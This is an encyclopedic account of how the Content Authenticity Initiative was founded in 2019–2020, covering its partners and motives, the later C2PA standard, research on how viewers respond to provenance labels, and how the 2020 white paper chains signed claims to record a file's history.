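# The founding of the Content Authenticity Initiative, 2019–2020

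## The November 2019 announcement and the coalition behind it

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a coalition led by the software company Adobe that promotes a common standard for recording who made a digital file and how people have changed it. Adobe announced the CAI on 4 November 2019 in Los Angeles at Adobe MAX, its conference for creative professionals. The New York Times Company and Twitter, the social network now called X, joined the announcement as partners.

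The founders wanted people to be able to judge what they saw online and creators to get credit for their work. They hoped to standardise what they called "attribution", the disclosure of who made or changed a file, what they changed and how. Engineers more often call such a record "provenance", a term from the art trade for the history of who has owned a painting.

### Metadata, hashes and signatures

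Most digital files already hold some information about themselves, called metadata. A photo straight from a camera usually includes the date and the camera model, and often the location. The photographer or a picture desk can add a name and a caption. Metadata is very useful for filing pictures, but it does little to show whether they can be trusted, because anyone with free software can change the name or date without leaving a record of the change in the file.

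Metadata is also easily lost. A screenshot of a photo is a new file with none of the original's metadata. Social networks commonly strip metadata from uploaded files, and the Adobe research scientist John Collomosse has openly admitted this, Weatherbed reports in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, a 2025 article for the technology site The Verge. Someone who then sees the picture has no way of knowing that a record ever existed.

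In its 2020 post *Adobe Reinforces Commitment to Content Authenticity*, the Content Authenticity Initiative said that people who shared their work had no viable or standard way to attach their name to it or outline their edits. That is a little overstated, since photographers had had standard byline fields for decades, though a stranger could change those fields without being detected.

One cryptographic tool for this is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. A common type is always 64 characters long, whether the data are a one-line note or a feature film. Changing a single pixel of a photo produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. So anyone who knows the original file's hash can check whether another file is identical to it.

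A hash alone does not show who vouches for the file, and a forger could alter the photo and supply a new hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer has two matching keys, one secret and one public. The signer's software hashes the data and combines the hash with the secret key to produce a code. Anyone with the public key can check that the code matches both the key and the data, and nobody can produce a code that passes without the secret key.

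Anyone checking a signature also needs to know who owns the key. A certificate is a small file in which an issuer states, under its own signature, that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's real site from an imitation. A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide which issuers to trust.

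The blogger Sean Goedecke gives an example of how these parts combine in the standard that eventually grew out of the CAI. A camera signs a record of a photo when it takes it. If the photographer then edits the photo in Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, the program keeps the camera's record and adds a second one noting the use of Photoshop, signed with a key that traces back to Adobe. Anyone who receives the file can check both records, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the picture or the records. The signatures can't prevent someone from deleting the records altogether, which leaves a file that looks like any other file without them.

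### What Adobe promised and what it had not decided

In the press release announcing the initiative, Adobe (2019) said it was developing an opt-in system that would let creators and publishers securely attach attribution data to content they chose to share. Viewers would get an "attribution trail" intended to give them more confidence in the content. Adobe showed the MAX audience a prototype inside Photoshop. The three founders planned to start the work properly at a summit with a larger group of technology and media companies "in the coming months".

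According to Adobe's launch post, *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019), a technical team at the company was "exploring a high-level framework architecture" and wanted comments from industry partners. Adobe meant the framework to be open and extensible, so that any company could build it into its own products, and invited other companies to join a working group. The partners also promised to teach the public to evaluate digital media.

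Reporters noticed that the announcement left out a lot, and they kept asking how anyone would know that the attribution data were genuine. Axios' *Adobe, Twitter, NYT launch effort to fight deepfakes* (2019) describes the options at the time. Most early attempts at authentication had used a blockchain, a list of transactions that is shared by many computers and that nobody can alter afterwards. Blockchains can increase trust but are harder to interact with. The alternative was a database controlled by one company, which would technically be able to change the entries. Adobe told Axios that it had not chosen a mechanism and wanted its partners to have a say. The CAI answered in August 2020 with a white paper that proposed a design based on signed records.

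A second weakness was that people might be able to remove the tag. In *Adobe and Twitter are designing a system for permanently attaching artists' names*, The Verge's report on launch day, Robertson noted that Adobe had not explained precisely how it would keep the tag secure or stop people from copying a picture without it. Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief product officer, said the summit would work out some of the technical details. Robertson also saw that tags are not worth much if anyone can strip them off, but that a system that protects them by tightly controlling what people can do with an image would have the same drawbacks as digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on e-books and films.

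The tool had no release date either, and nearly a year passed before any customers could try it. Robertson (2020), in *Adobe is adding its 'content authenticity' tool to the latest Photoshop beta*, reported in October 2020 that some subscribers to Creative Cloud, Adobe's software bundle, would get an extra panel in a test version of Photoshop. According to SlashGear's *Here's how Adobe plans to make digital art theft impossible*, users could attach a thumbnail of the image, a "produced by" credit and information about their edits, and choose which of these to include. Adobe also planned to bring the feature to Behance, its site for showing creative work. The feature was still opt-in, as Adobe had promised.

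### What each founder brought

Marc Lavallee, head of research and development at The New York Times Company, said in the press release that combating misinformation would take "the entire ecosystem—creators, publishers and platforms". The initiative's founders corresponded almost exactly to those three groups.

Many pictures are edited in Adobe's Photoshop, where software can record changes as they happen, which is much easier than reconstructing them later. Adobe could put the technology into its own products and still leave the standard open to competitors. Its main spokesman, executive vice president and general counsel Dana Rao, called an industry-wide system "a formidable challenge". Belsky was more optimistic, and thought many creators would be happy to provide the information and consumers would eventually expect it.

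The Times, the publisher in the coalition, had been working on the same problem. In July 2019, less than four months before the announcement, its research and development team had launched the News Provenance Project. *The New York Times Introduces the News Provenance Project* (Price, 2019) reproduces the team's reasoning that if a newspaper published photos on a blockchain, with each later change as a new entry, readers might be able to find out where a photo came from and whether anyone had edited it after publication. The team worked with IBM and planned to run its trial until late 2019, so the trial was scheduled to be still running when Lavallee spoke for the CAI.

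This probably explains much of why the Times joined. In civictech.guide's *News Provenance Project*, the team describes experiments in publishing photojournalism "with metadata persistently attached", which is close to what Adobe was proposing to build. The team's findings also support this explanation. *New York Times publishes details about its blockchain prototype project* (The Block, 2020) reports that the Times released them in June 2020. According to Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, the team had concluded that a lot would have to change structurally in how photos work online before any solution could spread. A coalition with a toolmaker and a social network could conceivably bring about changes that one newspaper could not make alone.

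The case is circumstantial, though. The Times published its conclusions seven months after it had joined, and Adobe did not mention the project in the press release or the launch post. The Times also did not bring the CAI a finished technology. *Could We Fight Misinformation With Blockchain Technology?* (Reddy, 2020) excerpts a passage in which the Times's research team described the blockchain work as one of several explorations.

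Twitter was the distribution platform and in some ways the most important partner. If a social network strips out attribution data on upload, readers lose it even when Photoshop has recorded it and a newspaper has preserved it. Robertson pointed out that many photos and webcomics circulate anonymously on platforms like Twitter. But Twitter's contribution was the vaguest. Del Harvey, its vice president for trust and safety, welcomed the partnership and spoke of finding new ways to support Twitter's existing efforts. She did not commit Twitter to keeping attribution data on uploaded files or showing it to users.

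The founders did not include a camera maker or chip maker. This left a gap, because a record that begins in Photoshop cannot establish what came out of the camera. Axios named a start-up, Truepic, that was working on this problem with a secure path starting the moment someone takes a photo or video.

### From the first summit to a standards body

Axios had reported that the summit would take place in December 2019 at Adobe's headquarters. It took place in January 2020, and 59 organisations attended. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI Symposium 2023* (2023) lists the main themes as media literacy, context and intent, and the search for a solution that would bring trust and transparency while limiting what bad actors could do with it. It also credits the discussions with laying the foundation for the later standard, though this is the coalition's own judgment almost four years later,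 and the themes it lists are broad. Still, the attendance shows real interest in an initiative that had launched only two months earlier with three founders.

Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, a parallel effort to the CAI that came out of the news business. Its members wanted to attach signals to news items to demonstrate their integrity, so that a reader could tell a real BBC report from a doctored copy. Because the two groups had overlapping aims, they could easily have produced incompatible formats, and platforms would more likely have supported neither than both.

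On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write one technical specification for both the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin. In the founding release, C2PA (2021) said it would define what information goes with each type of file, how software stores and presents it, and how to identify evidence of tampering. It described an "end-to-end" system running from the capturing device to the person who views the result. Arm and Intel design chips, and Truepic had built secure photo capture into smartphone hardware, so the coalition could cover the capture of a photo, which the three founders of 2019 could not.

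Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter announced the CAI, but only Adobe was among the six founders of the body that would write its standard.

In *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee*, published in May 2021, CAI director Parsons wrote that specification work was moving to C2PA, while the CAI would concentrate on education, advocacy, prototypes of real uses and making sure that different tools could work together. Project Origin also continued its own work among news organisations. C2PA published the standard that the 2019 press release had promised, though under a different name, releasing a draft in September 2021 and a full specification in early 2022. Signed records that follow the standard are now publicly called Content Credentials.

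### What became of Twitter and the Times

Twitter joined C2PA less than three months after C2PA was founded. On 13 May 2021 C2PA (2021) announced that Twitter had joined its steering committee, and credited it as a co-author of the CAI's white paper. The announcement described Twitter's role as making sure that the standard could work "at social media scale". C2PA still named Twitter among its members when it released the full specification.

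Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Weatherbed reports that the company pulled out of the CAI "without explanation" after the purchase, but she gives no date. When she contacted X for the article, the company pointed her to its policy on deceptive media. C2PA (2024) listed its steering committee on 7 May 2024, when the AI company OpenAI joined, and neither Twitter nor X was on the list. The company therefore left C2PA's leadership within about eighteen months after the takeover, but the evidence does not give a more precise date.

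X has since moved toward a weaker kind of disclosure. *X is working on 'Made with AI' labels*, a 2026 item in The Verge, describes a planned switch that would let users declare that a picture or video is synthetic or manipulated. The Verge suggests that X may be responding to an Indian order that social platforms adopt provenance systems. The switch relies on users' honesty, which signed records were supposed to make unnecessary. Other large social networks now help run the standard. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026.

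The Times's position is less clear. It did not help found C2PA and was not on the May 2024 steering committee list. Its most visible dealings with the technology in 2026 were hostile. In November, the paper told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, the newest version, on Times assignments. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, reports that Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of the photo department's deputies, sent the instruction and that a Times spokesman confirmed it.

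According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (anoni.net community, 2026), the email warned that the new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave a photo with metadata identifying it as AI-generated. Adobe's programs add these labels in the C2PA format whenever someone uses certain generative tools. Adobe says that Californian and European law require the labels and that users cannot turn them off. The fuller editing history in Photoshop, which Adobe calls Content Credentials, remains optional.

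The Times, a founder of the CAI, told its photographers to avoid software from Adobe, another founder, because of records in the format that the CAI helped to create. Its editors objected to a blunt label on an honest photograph. Somebody who cares about accurate provenance could well object to that, so the instruction should not be read as the Times giving up on provenance. The reports describe the Times as neither a current nor a former member of the CAI, so it is unclear whether it still takes part. It has plainly not had the leading role in the standard that Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC have had.

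### The CAI inside Adobe in 2026

As of September 2026 the CAI reported more than 5,000 members. That number includes individuals, so it should not be compared directly with the 59 organisations of January 2020. The CAI's public directory, which had 1,053 entries in September 2026, is a fairer comparison because it mainly covers organisations and partner companies, along with members who have chosen to be listed. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026) gives a higher figure of "more than 6,000 members and affiliates" as of early 2026, but attributes them to C2PA. It also presents OpenAI's seat on the steering committee as news, two years after OpenAI took it, so the CAI's own count is the better one to use.

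Despite its many members, the CAI is a unit of Adobe with Adobe staff, not an independent organisation. Adobe's profile of its head, *Andy Parsons*, gives his title as "Senior Director of the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe". C2PA, by contrast, is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation affiliate that hosts standards groups. Adobe sits on C2PA's steering committee alongside its competitors and several hardware firms, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists Sony as a co-chair as of December 2026.

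## Why the founders chose attribution

The people who launched the CAI agreed on the remedy but had different problems in mind. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, was thinking of deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or voices made with AI). He told Axios that the answer was "transparency", and that people would make good choices if they knew who and what to trust.

In Adobe's press release, Marc Lavallee of The New York Times described finding trusted news online as one of the biggest challenges for the paper's readers. He said the initiative would lay the groundwork for combating misinformation through open standards. Misinformation is a much wider category than deepfakes. It includes genuine photos with false captions, which can be made without AI.

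Adobe's Scott Belsky wanted artists to get credit. At the launch he promised a standard that would let creators "put their mark on their work" on any platform, according to PhotoShelter's *Adobe Wants to Help Authenticate Your Photos. What Should Photographers Think?* (2019). Belsky had co-founded the portfolio site Behance. Will Allen, who led Behance, wrote in the Content Authenticity Initiative's 2020 post that he constantly heard about the need for credit, and argued that exposure plus attribution equals opportunity. Belsky was still making the case for credit more than five years after the launch, in *Reimagining the artist’s signature so creative people can thrive* (2025).

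These motives call for different records. An illustrator who wants credit needs a name that stays with the picture, even if software generated half of it. Someone worried about deepfakes needs to know how the picture was made, and may not need a name at all. A newspaper mainly wants readers to tell its real photos from imitations. One file format can hold all of these records, which probably helped bring the coalition together, but a format that gets artists credit could still do nothing about fake news.

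The press release and the launch post from Adobe do not include the word "deepfake" and use more general language about authenticity and trust. Reporters chose their own angles; Axios' headline was about fighting deepfakes, while the headline on Robertson's report for The Verge was about artists' names.

By October 2020 Rao was putting deepfakes first. In an interview for Vanian's *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes* (2020), he said media companies saw them as "an existential threat to their businesses". On the same day, Adobe's *The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance* (2020) called credit for creators "another critical reason" for attribution. Adobe may simply have been tailoring its message to each audience.

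### The argument against relying on detection

*The Content Authenticity Initiative*, the August 2020 white paper by Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues, names three remedies for inauthentic content: detection, education and attribution. They wanted all three but thought detection would run into problems.

Detection means looking for signs that a file is fake, with software, human checkers or both. Rosenthol and colleagues expected it to reduce deceptive content, but they also expected an "escalating arms race" in which forgers would get faster and better and detectors would struggle to keep up. Rao made the same argument to Vanian and said the race showed no sign of slowing down.

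Education, which teaches people how disinformation works and when to trust what they see, can make viewers more careful. But even a careful viewer can't tell where a photo came from if the file contains no information about its origin.

The founders proposed attribution as a way to help honest people show where their files came from and let viewers draw their own conclusions. Forgers have every reason to defeat a detector, but an honest photographer benefits from cooperating with a system that records her work. Rao also feared that if fakes became common, people "will not believe the lies nor the truth". A signed history might help viewers believe a genuine photo, which catching one fake does little to achieve.

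Attribution is weakest when a file has no record. Forgers will not volunteer an honest history of their forgeries, so attribution only hurts them if viewers become suspicious of files that lack one. In 2020 that would have meant being suspicious of nearly everything. Vanian's article says users could see how a deepfake was made, including the original photo, but omits that this would work only if the deepfake's maker had kept the record.

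### The evidence in 2020, and detection since

Andy Parsons, the CAI's director, supplied most of the supporting evidence. In *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative* (Parsons, 2020), a talk to photo metadata specialists, he cited the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition for software that identifies deepfakes. Accuracy had reached 65%, which he said "falls well short of needs". Random guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos. The figure is good evidence that detection was poor in 2020, but much weaker evidence for an arms race, because a single score can't show whether detectors were catching up with deepfakes or falling behind.

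In *CAI Achieves Milestone*, his post on the white paper, Parsons cited a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said that altered or synthetic images and videos create confusion about the facts of current events. That shows public concern, but it isn't evidence for choosing attribution over the other remedies. Parsons called work on detection "important" in the same post.

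In studies since then, people have done badly at spotting fakes by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photos from AI-generated ones in a set of 120 deliberately difficult images, and were right 54% of the time. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people scored 69% on everyday scenes and 60% on a harder set of special scenarios, where they recognised 79% of the real images but only 40% of the AI-generated ones. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people did about as well as chance at identifying synthetic faces, and found them more trustworthy than real ones. Hany Farid also co-wrote the white paper.

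All of these tests measured people, so the results can't be compared with the 65% for software. They support the founders' belief that viewers need help, but they don't settle whether detection software is falling behind the fakes. Detection and signed records also can't replace each other, because a detector estimates whether a picture is synthetic, while a signed record documents how someone produced the file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* points out that even a valid record does not verify that the event in the picture took place.

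### What attribution would have done about the Pelosi video

In his talk, Parsons answered the question "Why now?" with a video from May 2019. Someone had slowed down real footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk and slurring her words. Facebook refused to take it down. Parsons called it a "cheapfake", a fake that takes only simple editing.

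The Pelosi video is an odd example for a case based on deepfakes because AI had not generated her face or voice. A tool that looks for traces of AI would have found nothing. The dispute with Facebook was also about what a platform should do with a misleading video, which a better detector would not have settled.

Attribution would have helped in some circumstances. If the editor had used software that recorded changes, and had left that feature on, viewers could have seen that someone had altered the video's speed. If the original footage had been signed and the editor had carelessly left the old record in place, the edited video would have failed verification. But anyone trying to deceive people would presumably have turned the feature off or deleted the record, leaving the video with no record of its origin or edits, like almost every other video in 2019.

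A signed original would still have helped a fact-checker, who could have compared the two versions and shown which one came from the broadcaster. But ordinary viewers would have benefited only if someone made that comparison and the result reached them.

### PhotoShelter's objections and Belsky's prediction

Allen Murabayashi, who co-founded PhotoShelter and wrote its post on the launch, saw several of these problems in November 2019. He thought Adobe's motives seemed sincere but complained that the company had not defined its goal. In his view, the project would be great for creators if it put attribution first, but great for news sources and only good for creators if it put authenticity first. Adobe's changes of emphasis over the following year suggest that his complaint was justified.

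He also thought the coalition was too small. Some social networks stripped metadata, and other sites kept it but rarely displayed it. Top news organisations already checked their sources and credited photographers, so he saw little gain from the Times joining. He thought Twitter mattered more, but he expected the initiative to fail without Facebook, Instagram and others.

More platforms have since joined the effort, but they don't all show viewers the same thing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) follows one AI-generated image with Content Credentials across five platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn automatically displayed an icon that opened the record. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the user opted into one. Murabayashi's objection therefore still has some force, though it now applies more to how platforms display credentials than to how many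 have joined.

His most serious objection was that falsehoods spread even when labeled. People share satire, and their friends take it seriously. He wanted platforms to stop amplifying inauthentic material, for example by removing the share link, and thought misuse would otherwise remain rampant.

Belsky answered that "over time consumers will expect content to come with attribution". Murabayashi quoted this prediction and called it fallacious. Yet the founders' argument depends on it more than on any other premise, because a forger loses nothing by leaving out a record that nobody expects. If consumers did come to expect attribution, people who couldn't provide it would be at a disadvantage. Kaveh Waddell of Axios warned at the launch that verification that isn't easily accessible could create an "information underclass", whose material others could easily dismiss because its makers lacked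 the resources to verify it. He also noted that proof of a story's source would not persuade a reader who already distrusted that source.

### Do records change what viewers believe?

In 2019 the founders had little evidence on how viewers would react to provenance records. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues tested this with 595 people in the United States and Britain in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). Parsons and his Adobe colleague Pia Blumenthal were two of the paper's five authors.

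Each participant saw a mock Twitter feed with nine real images and videos, mostly from the archives of the fact-checking site Snopes. They rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each one and how much they agreed with a claim about it. Then they rated the same posts again, now with an icon that opened the file's history. About half of the participants saw only complete, valid histories. The others also saw some marked "incomplete", which meant that a program had failed to record an edit, or "invalid", which meant that someone had tampered with the record.

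The records worked well against two deceptive composites, pictures assembled from several sources. Agreement with the false claims fell by 0.92 points for one type of composite and 0.82 for the other. But Feng and colleagues had written the histories themselves, partly from Snopes's investigations, and had disclosed the editing, which real forgers would rarely do.

The results for honest posts were less encouraging. The table shows the average change in trust after people saw the records. A post counted as honest if its claim matched what the picture showed.

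| Record shown | Honest posts | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| In order, in a feed where all were | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 |
| In order, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

A valid record raised trust in an honest post by at most a fifth of a point, while an invalid one lowered it by more than a point. The rows cover different posts, but Feng and colleagues also compared reactions to the same news article with different records. Trust fell by 1.13 points more when people saw an invalid record than when they saw a valid one. This comparison is more reliable because no group rated the feed twice without records, so some of the before-and-after change may come from taking a second look.

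Feng and colleagues think that people confused the record's credibility with the picture's. One participant liked the coloured icon because it showed "there could be a problem with the image", when it showed a problem with the record. Yet participants rated their own understanding of the system at 4.11 out of 5. This confusion matters because a record can become incomplete innocently, for instance when a photographer crops a picture in an older program.

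A larger study, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, found more benefit for publishers. Its 6,114 participants in the United States, Britain and Norway saw news previews in late 2024. Compared with no label, a Content Credentials logo raised trust in the news source by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Adding the photographer, date and place raised it by 0.29, and a full panel with edits and verification by 0.50. Outlets with low trust, such as the British tabloid The Sun, gained slightly more as a group than trusted ones such as the BBC.

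This is good news for a newspaper that wants readers to trust it, but the experiment used only stock and editorial images, with no fakes, so it did not test whether readers could tell true from false. The labels also raised trust even though Trattner and colleagues had filled gaps in the records with invented details and used identical placeholder text for the edits.

The BBC's own results are harder to interpret. Trattner and colleagues cite a BBC study in which the labels increased trust among 83% of participants, but Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* quotes a description of the effect as "primarily neutral", with some indication of increased trust.

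Smaller experiments support the idea that viewers misread the labels. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, a 2025 study of 202 people, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues compared a C2PA label and two simpler labels against no label at all. All three labels described only the image, but they raised trust in the article and had no significant effect on trust in the image. Asked what the label meant, 44% chose "How trustworthy the article is". Only 2% to 6% clicked for an explanation, depending on the design.

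Labels can also affect whether people believe unlabelled pictures. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, half of them genuine and half made or altered with AI. Some participants saw warnings on three of the AI images. The warnings lowered belief in those images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by about 0.02. The increase was clear only for genuine photos, though the study was too small to rule out a similar effect for unlabelled fakes.

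That small increase runs against Belsky's prediction. He needed people to doubt a picture when its record was missing, but people who get used to AI warnings may assume a picture without one is real. Content Credentials can carry both records and AI warnings, so viewers would have to learn which was missing before they could conclude anything from its absence.

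## How the 2020 white paper records a file's history

The CAI published its white paper, *The Content Authenticity Initiative: Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution*, at the start of August 2020, most likely on 3 August. The Verge's *Some Photoshop users can try Adobe’s anti-misinformation system later this year* (2020) covered the paper as newly released that day, though PetaPixel's *This is How Adobe’s Upcoming Photo ‘Authenticity’ System Will Work* (2020) described the details as "released today" a day later.

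Parsons listed eleven authors from nine organisations. Leonard Rosenthol, Eric Scouten and Parsons worked for Adobe. The other eight organisations each supplied one author: the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft, The New York Times Company, Truepic, Stanford's Center for Blockchain Research, the University of California, Berkeley, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses. Twitter supplied one of the eleven further contributors but no author. The Content Authenticity Initiative nevertheless called Twitter a co-author in *Restoring Trust in the Age of (Dis)Information* (2020), as C2PA did later.

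### The goals

Rosenthol and colleagues set nine goals for the detailed specifications that would follow. Four describe what the specifications "must" do:

- respect the privacy of creators, publishers and consumers
- consider the needs of users throughout the world
- fit the way people already work, mostly through small additions to existing tools
- undergo critical review for possible misuse, including threats to human rights and vulnerable groups

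The other five describe what they "should" do:

- let people make verifiable statements about how they created and changed a file
- lead to tools that work together
- avoid unreasonable demands on performance
- avoid unreasonable complexity and cost
- leave room for new kinds of data

Oddly, the white paper uses only the word "should" when it calls for verifiable provenance, the reason for the whole project. The wording may not mean much, because the paper was not a finished specification. Rosenthol and colleagues also wanted the specifications to avoid judging whether a history was "good" or "bad". A checking program would only establish that the history belonged to the file, had the correct form and had not been tampered with.

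In his October 2020 talk, Parsons gave engineers a more practical list of requirements. They should invent as little new technology as possible, support all standard image, video, audio and document types, and keep the trail of claims intact as a file moves between tools. The system should allow cloud storage without requiring it. It should hold many kinds of information, including several assertions of the same type, and let later claims redact earlier assertions.

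Parsons also wanted programs to be able to hash claims and assertions consistently. Two programs can write the same facts with different spacing or in a different order, which produces different hashes. Without strict rules for formatting the data, unaltered records could fail the check.

### Assertions and claims

In the white paper, an "actor" is anyone or anything that takes part in the system, such as a person, a camera or a program. Actors make assertions about what they did to a file, when they did it and, if possible, on whose behalf. Parsons's list of assertion types includes identity, camera details, copyright, editing actions, thumbnails (small preview pictures) and location, which can be broad or precise.

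When the file reaches an important point in its life, such as capture, editing or publication, a program hashes each new assertion and gathers the hashes into a claim. It usually adds a hash of the asset and, if the file already has a history, a reference to the previous claim. It then hashes the finished claim and signs that hash with a secret key. In short:

> claimₙ = [ H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₖ), H(assetₙ), reference to claimₙ₋₁ ]
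>
> signatureₙ = Sign( secret key, H(claimₙ) )

H is the hash function, a₁ to aₖ are the assertions, and assetₙ is the version of the picture or other content that exists when the program creates the claim.

The signature covers only the claim, but it also protects the assertions because the claim contains their hashes. If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the hash in the claim, the signature fails. A later program can still redact an assertion without breaking the old signature, because the assertions are stored outside the claim and the list of hashes stays the same.

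The references join the claims into a chain. Parsons's list of core technologies includes HashLink, a format for links that also contain a hash of whatever they point to. Such a link would show if someone had replaced an older claim, but Parsons did not specify where the design would use HashLink.

The asset hash in a claim stops matching after the smallest change, unlike the fingerprints that platforms use to find known illegal images, which usually have to match a copy that someone has resized or compressed. TechCrunch's *Adobe’s plans for an online content attribution standard could have big implications* compares the hashes to these fingerprints.

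A program that stores the record inside the file can't hash the whole file, because adding the hash would change the file and make the hash wrong. C2PA later specified a solution in which the program reserves an empty space, hashes everything outside it, and then fills it with the record.

### Storage and formats

A program can put the assertions and claims inside the file, keep them in the cloud or split them between the two. Rosenthol and colleagues allowed all three options because some organisations avoid cloud storage more than others. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) counts this choice among the key technical decisions.

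Embedded records work without an internet connection and travel with the file, but they make it larger. Cloud records keep the file small, but the file then needs a link to them, and a website that strips metadata may well remove the link too. Some files, such as plain text files, have no place to embed a record, so C2PA's first specification allows the record to be stored in a separate file.

The design did not need a blockchain. Rosenthol and colleagues thought that one compulsory ledger for all content might not work at a global scale and would go against the spirit of decentralisation. Companies could still keep a second copy of claims on a blockchain, for instance to show that a cloud provider had not altered the claims it stored.

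Most of the technology was already in use. Assertions were typically in JSON, a text format that web programs use to exchange labelled data. Programs would find the claim through XMP, a metadata standard from Adobe. Parsons told TechCrunch that XMP itself was "editable, not verifiable", so the design relied on the signature to protect the record. He also listed JUMBF, a set of labelled boxes for storing extra data in JPEG pictures.

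For signatures, Rosenthol and colleagues chose the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), an established format for signed data. They recommended a stricter version that complies with the European Union's law on electronic signatures, and advised signers to get a time stamp from an independent service. The time stamp proves that the signature existed by a certain date. This matters most for old files, because under C2PA's later rules a record without a time stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

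Composite files need more than a simple chain. A magazine cover might combine a portrait, a stock photo of the sky and a drawing, each with its own history. Rosenthol and colleagues call these parts "ingredients". The program that makes the cover adds a special assertion that points to each ingredient's claims and assertions, whether these are in the new file or in the cloud. The history then branches, and a viewer can trace the portrait back to its photographer. Video and audio files are usually composites, since editors assemble them from many clips.

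### A news photo with three claims

The white paper describes how a photojournalist might use the system. She sets her camera to the news organisation's preferences for authorship, location, time and storage, registers her identity and takes her pictures. She edits them lightly, adds captions and sends them to a photo editor, who verifies the record, checks that it meets editorial standards and makes further edits. The organisation's publishing system carries the history through to its website.

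In a shortened example with three claims, a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, an editor crops it, and a newspaper publishes a smaller copy on its website.

| Claim | Assertions | Asset hash computed from | Previous claim | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Photographer, camera model, time, location, thumbnail | Full photo | None | Camera |
| Crop | Cropping, name of the program, new thumbnail | Cropped photo | Capture | Editing program |
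| Publication | Newspaper, date, resizing for the web | Web version | Crop | Newspaper |

The keys belong to the camera, the program and the newspaper, not to the photographer or the editor. The paper recommends this partly because managing keys is too complicated for most people.

A reader downloads the web version and opens it in a program that checks provenance. Rosenthol and colleagues describe the records in more detail than the checking, but the steps in C2PA's first specification can be adapted to their design:

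1. The program finds the newest claim, here the publication claim.
2. It checks the signature with the newspaper's public key, and checks that the newspaper's certificate is acceptable under the trust list.
3. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim.
4. It hashes the picture, leaving out the space that holds the record, and compares the result with the asset hash.

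The program can then follow the references back to the crop and capture claims and test their signatures and assertions in the same way. It can't test their asset hashes, because those came from the cropped and full photos, which the reader doesn't have. The web version wouldn't match either of the older hashes, even though everyone had been honest.

The editing program could have tested the older hashes earlier, when the editor opened the full photo, because it still had everything it needed to compare the photo with the capture claim. C2PA lets a program save the result of such a test in the new record, but the reader then has to trust that the program did the test.

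One weakness of the chain is that a dishonest program could replace the flooded street with a different picture and record only a crop, and all three signatures could still pass. The thumbnail in the capture claim gives some protection, because the claim contains the thumbnail's hash and a reader can compare the thumbnail with the published picture by eye. That would expose a different street, but probably not a small retouch.

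The effect of changing a single byte depends on where it is:

- In the web picture, the asset hash no longer matches. The signature still passes, so the program can establish that the picture has changed since publication, but not what changed.
- In an assertion, such as the time of capture, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the capture claim.
- In the capture claim itself, the camera's signature fails.

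Innocent changes have the same effect as malicious ones. For example, social networks routinely compress pictures, which alters far more than one byte. Rosenthol and colleagues expected the networks to record the compression themselves. In this example, that would add a fourth claim with a hash of the compressed picture. Fact-checkers could then add their findings to the record in a standard format called ClaimReview.

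The paper's statement that CAI data "survives these alterations" is therefore true only if the networks cooperate. If a network compresses a picture but leaves the old record in place, a genuine photo will look tampered with. PetaPixel immediately noted this dependence, and said the system also depended on camera makers and on software companies that compete with Adobe.

### What an illustrator can leave out

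Rosenthol and colleagues expected creative professionals to use the same system with different settings. An illustrator, for example, would turn on recording but switch off the detailed edit history and the thumbnails of unfinished work. A full history might give away her techniques, and viewers have less reason to worry about heavy editing because she is not presenting her picture as news.

An artist might use AI tools to turn a photo into a scene that never took place. Her editing program could record only the "before" and "after" versions, so viewers would see how much had changed without learning how she did it. She would then choose a marketplace or stock photo site that preserved the record, so her name stayed with the picture.

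TechCrunch called the data "somewhat modular" and gave the example of a photographer who records his edits but leaves out his name because publishing it would be dangerous. Nobody can change an assertion once it is part of a claim, so the white paper strongly suggests that programs show creators a preview before they sign anything.

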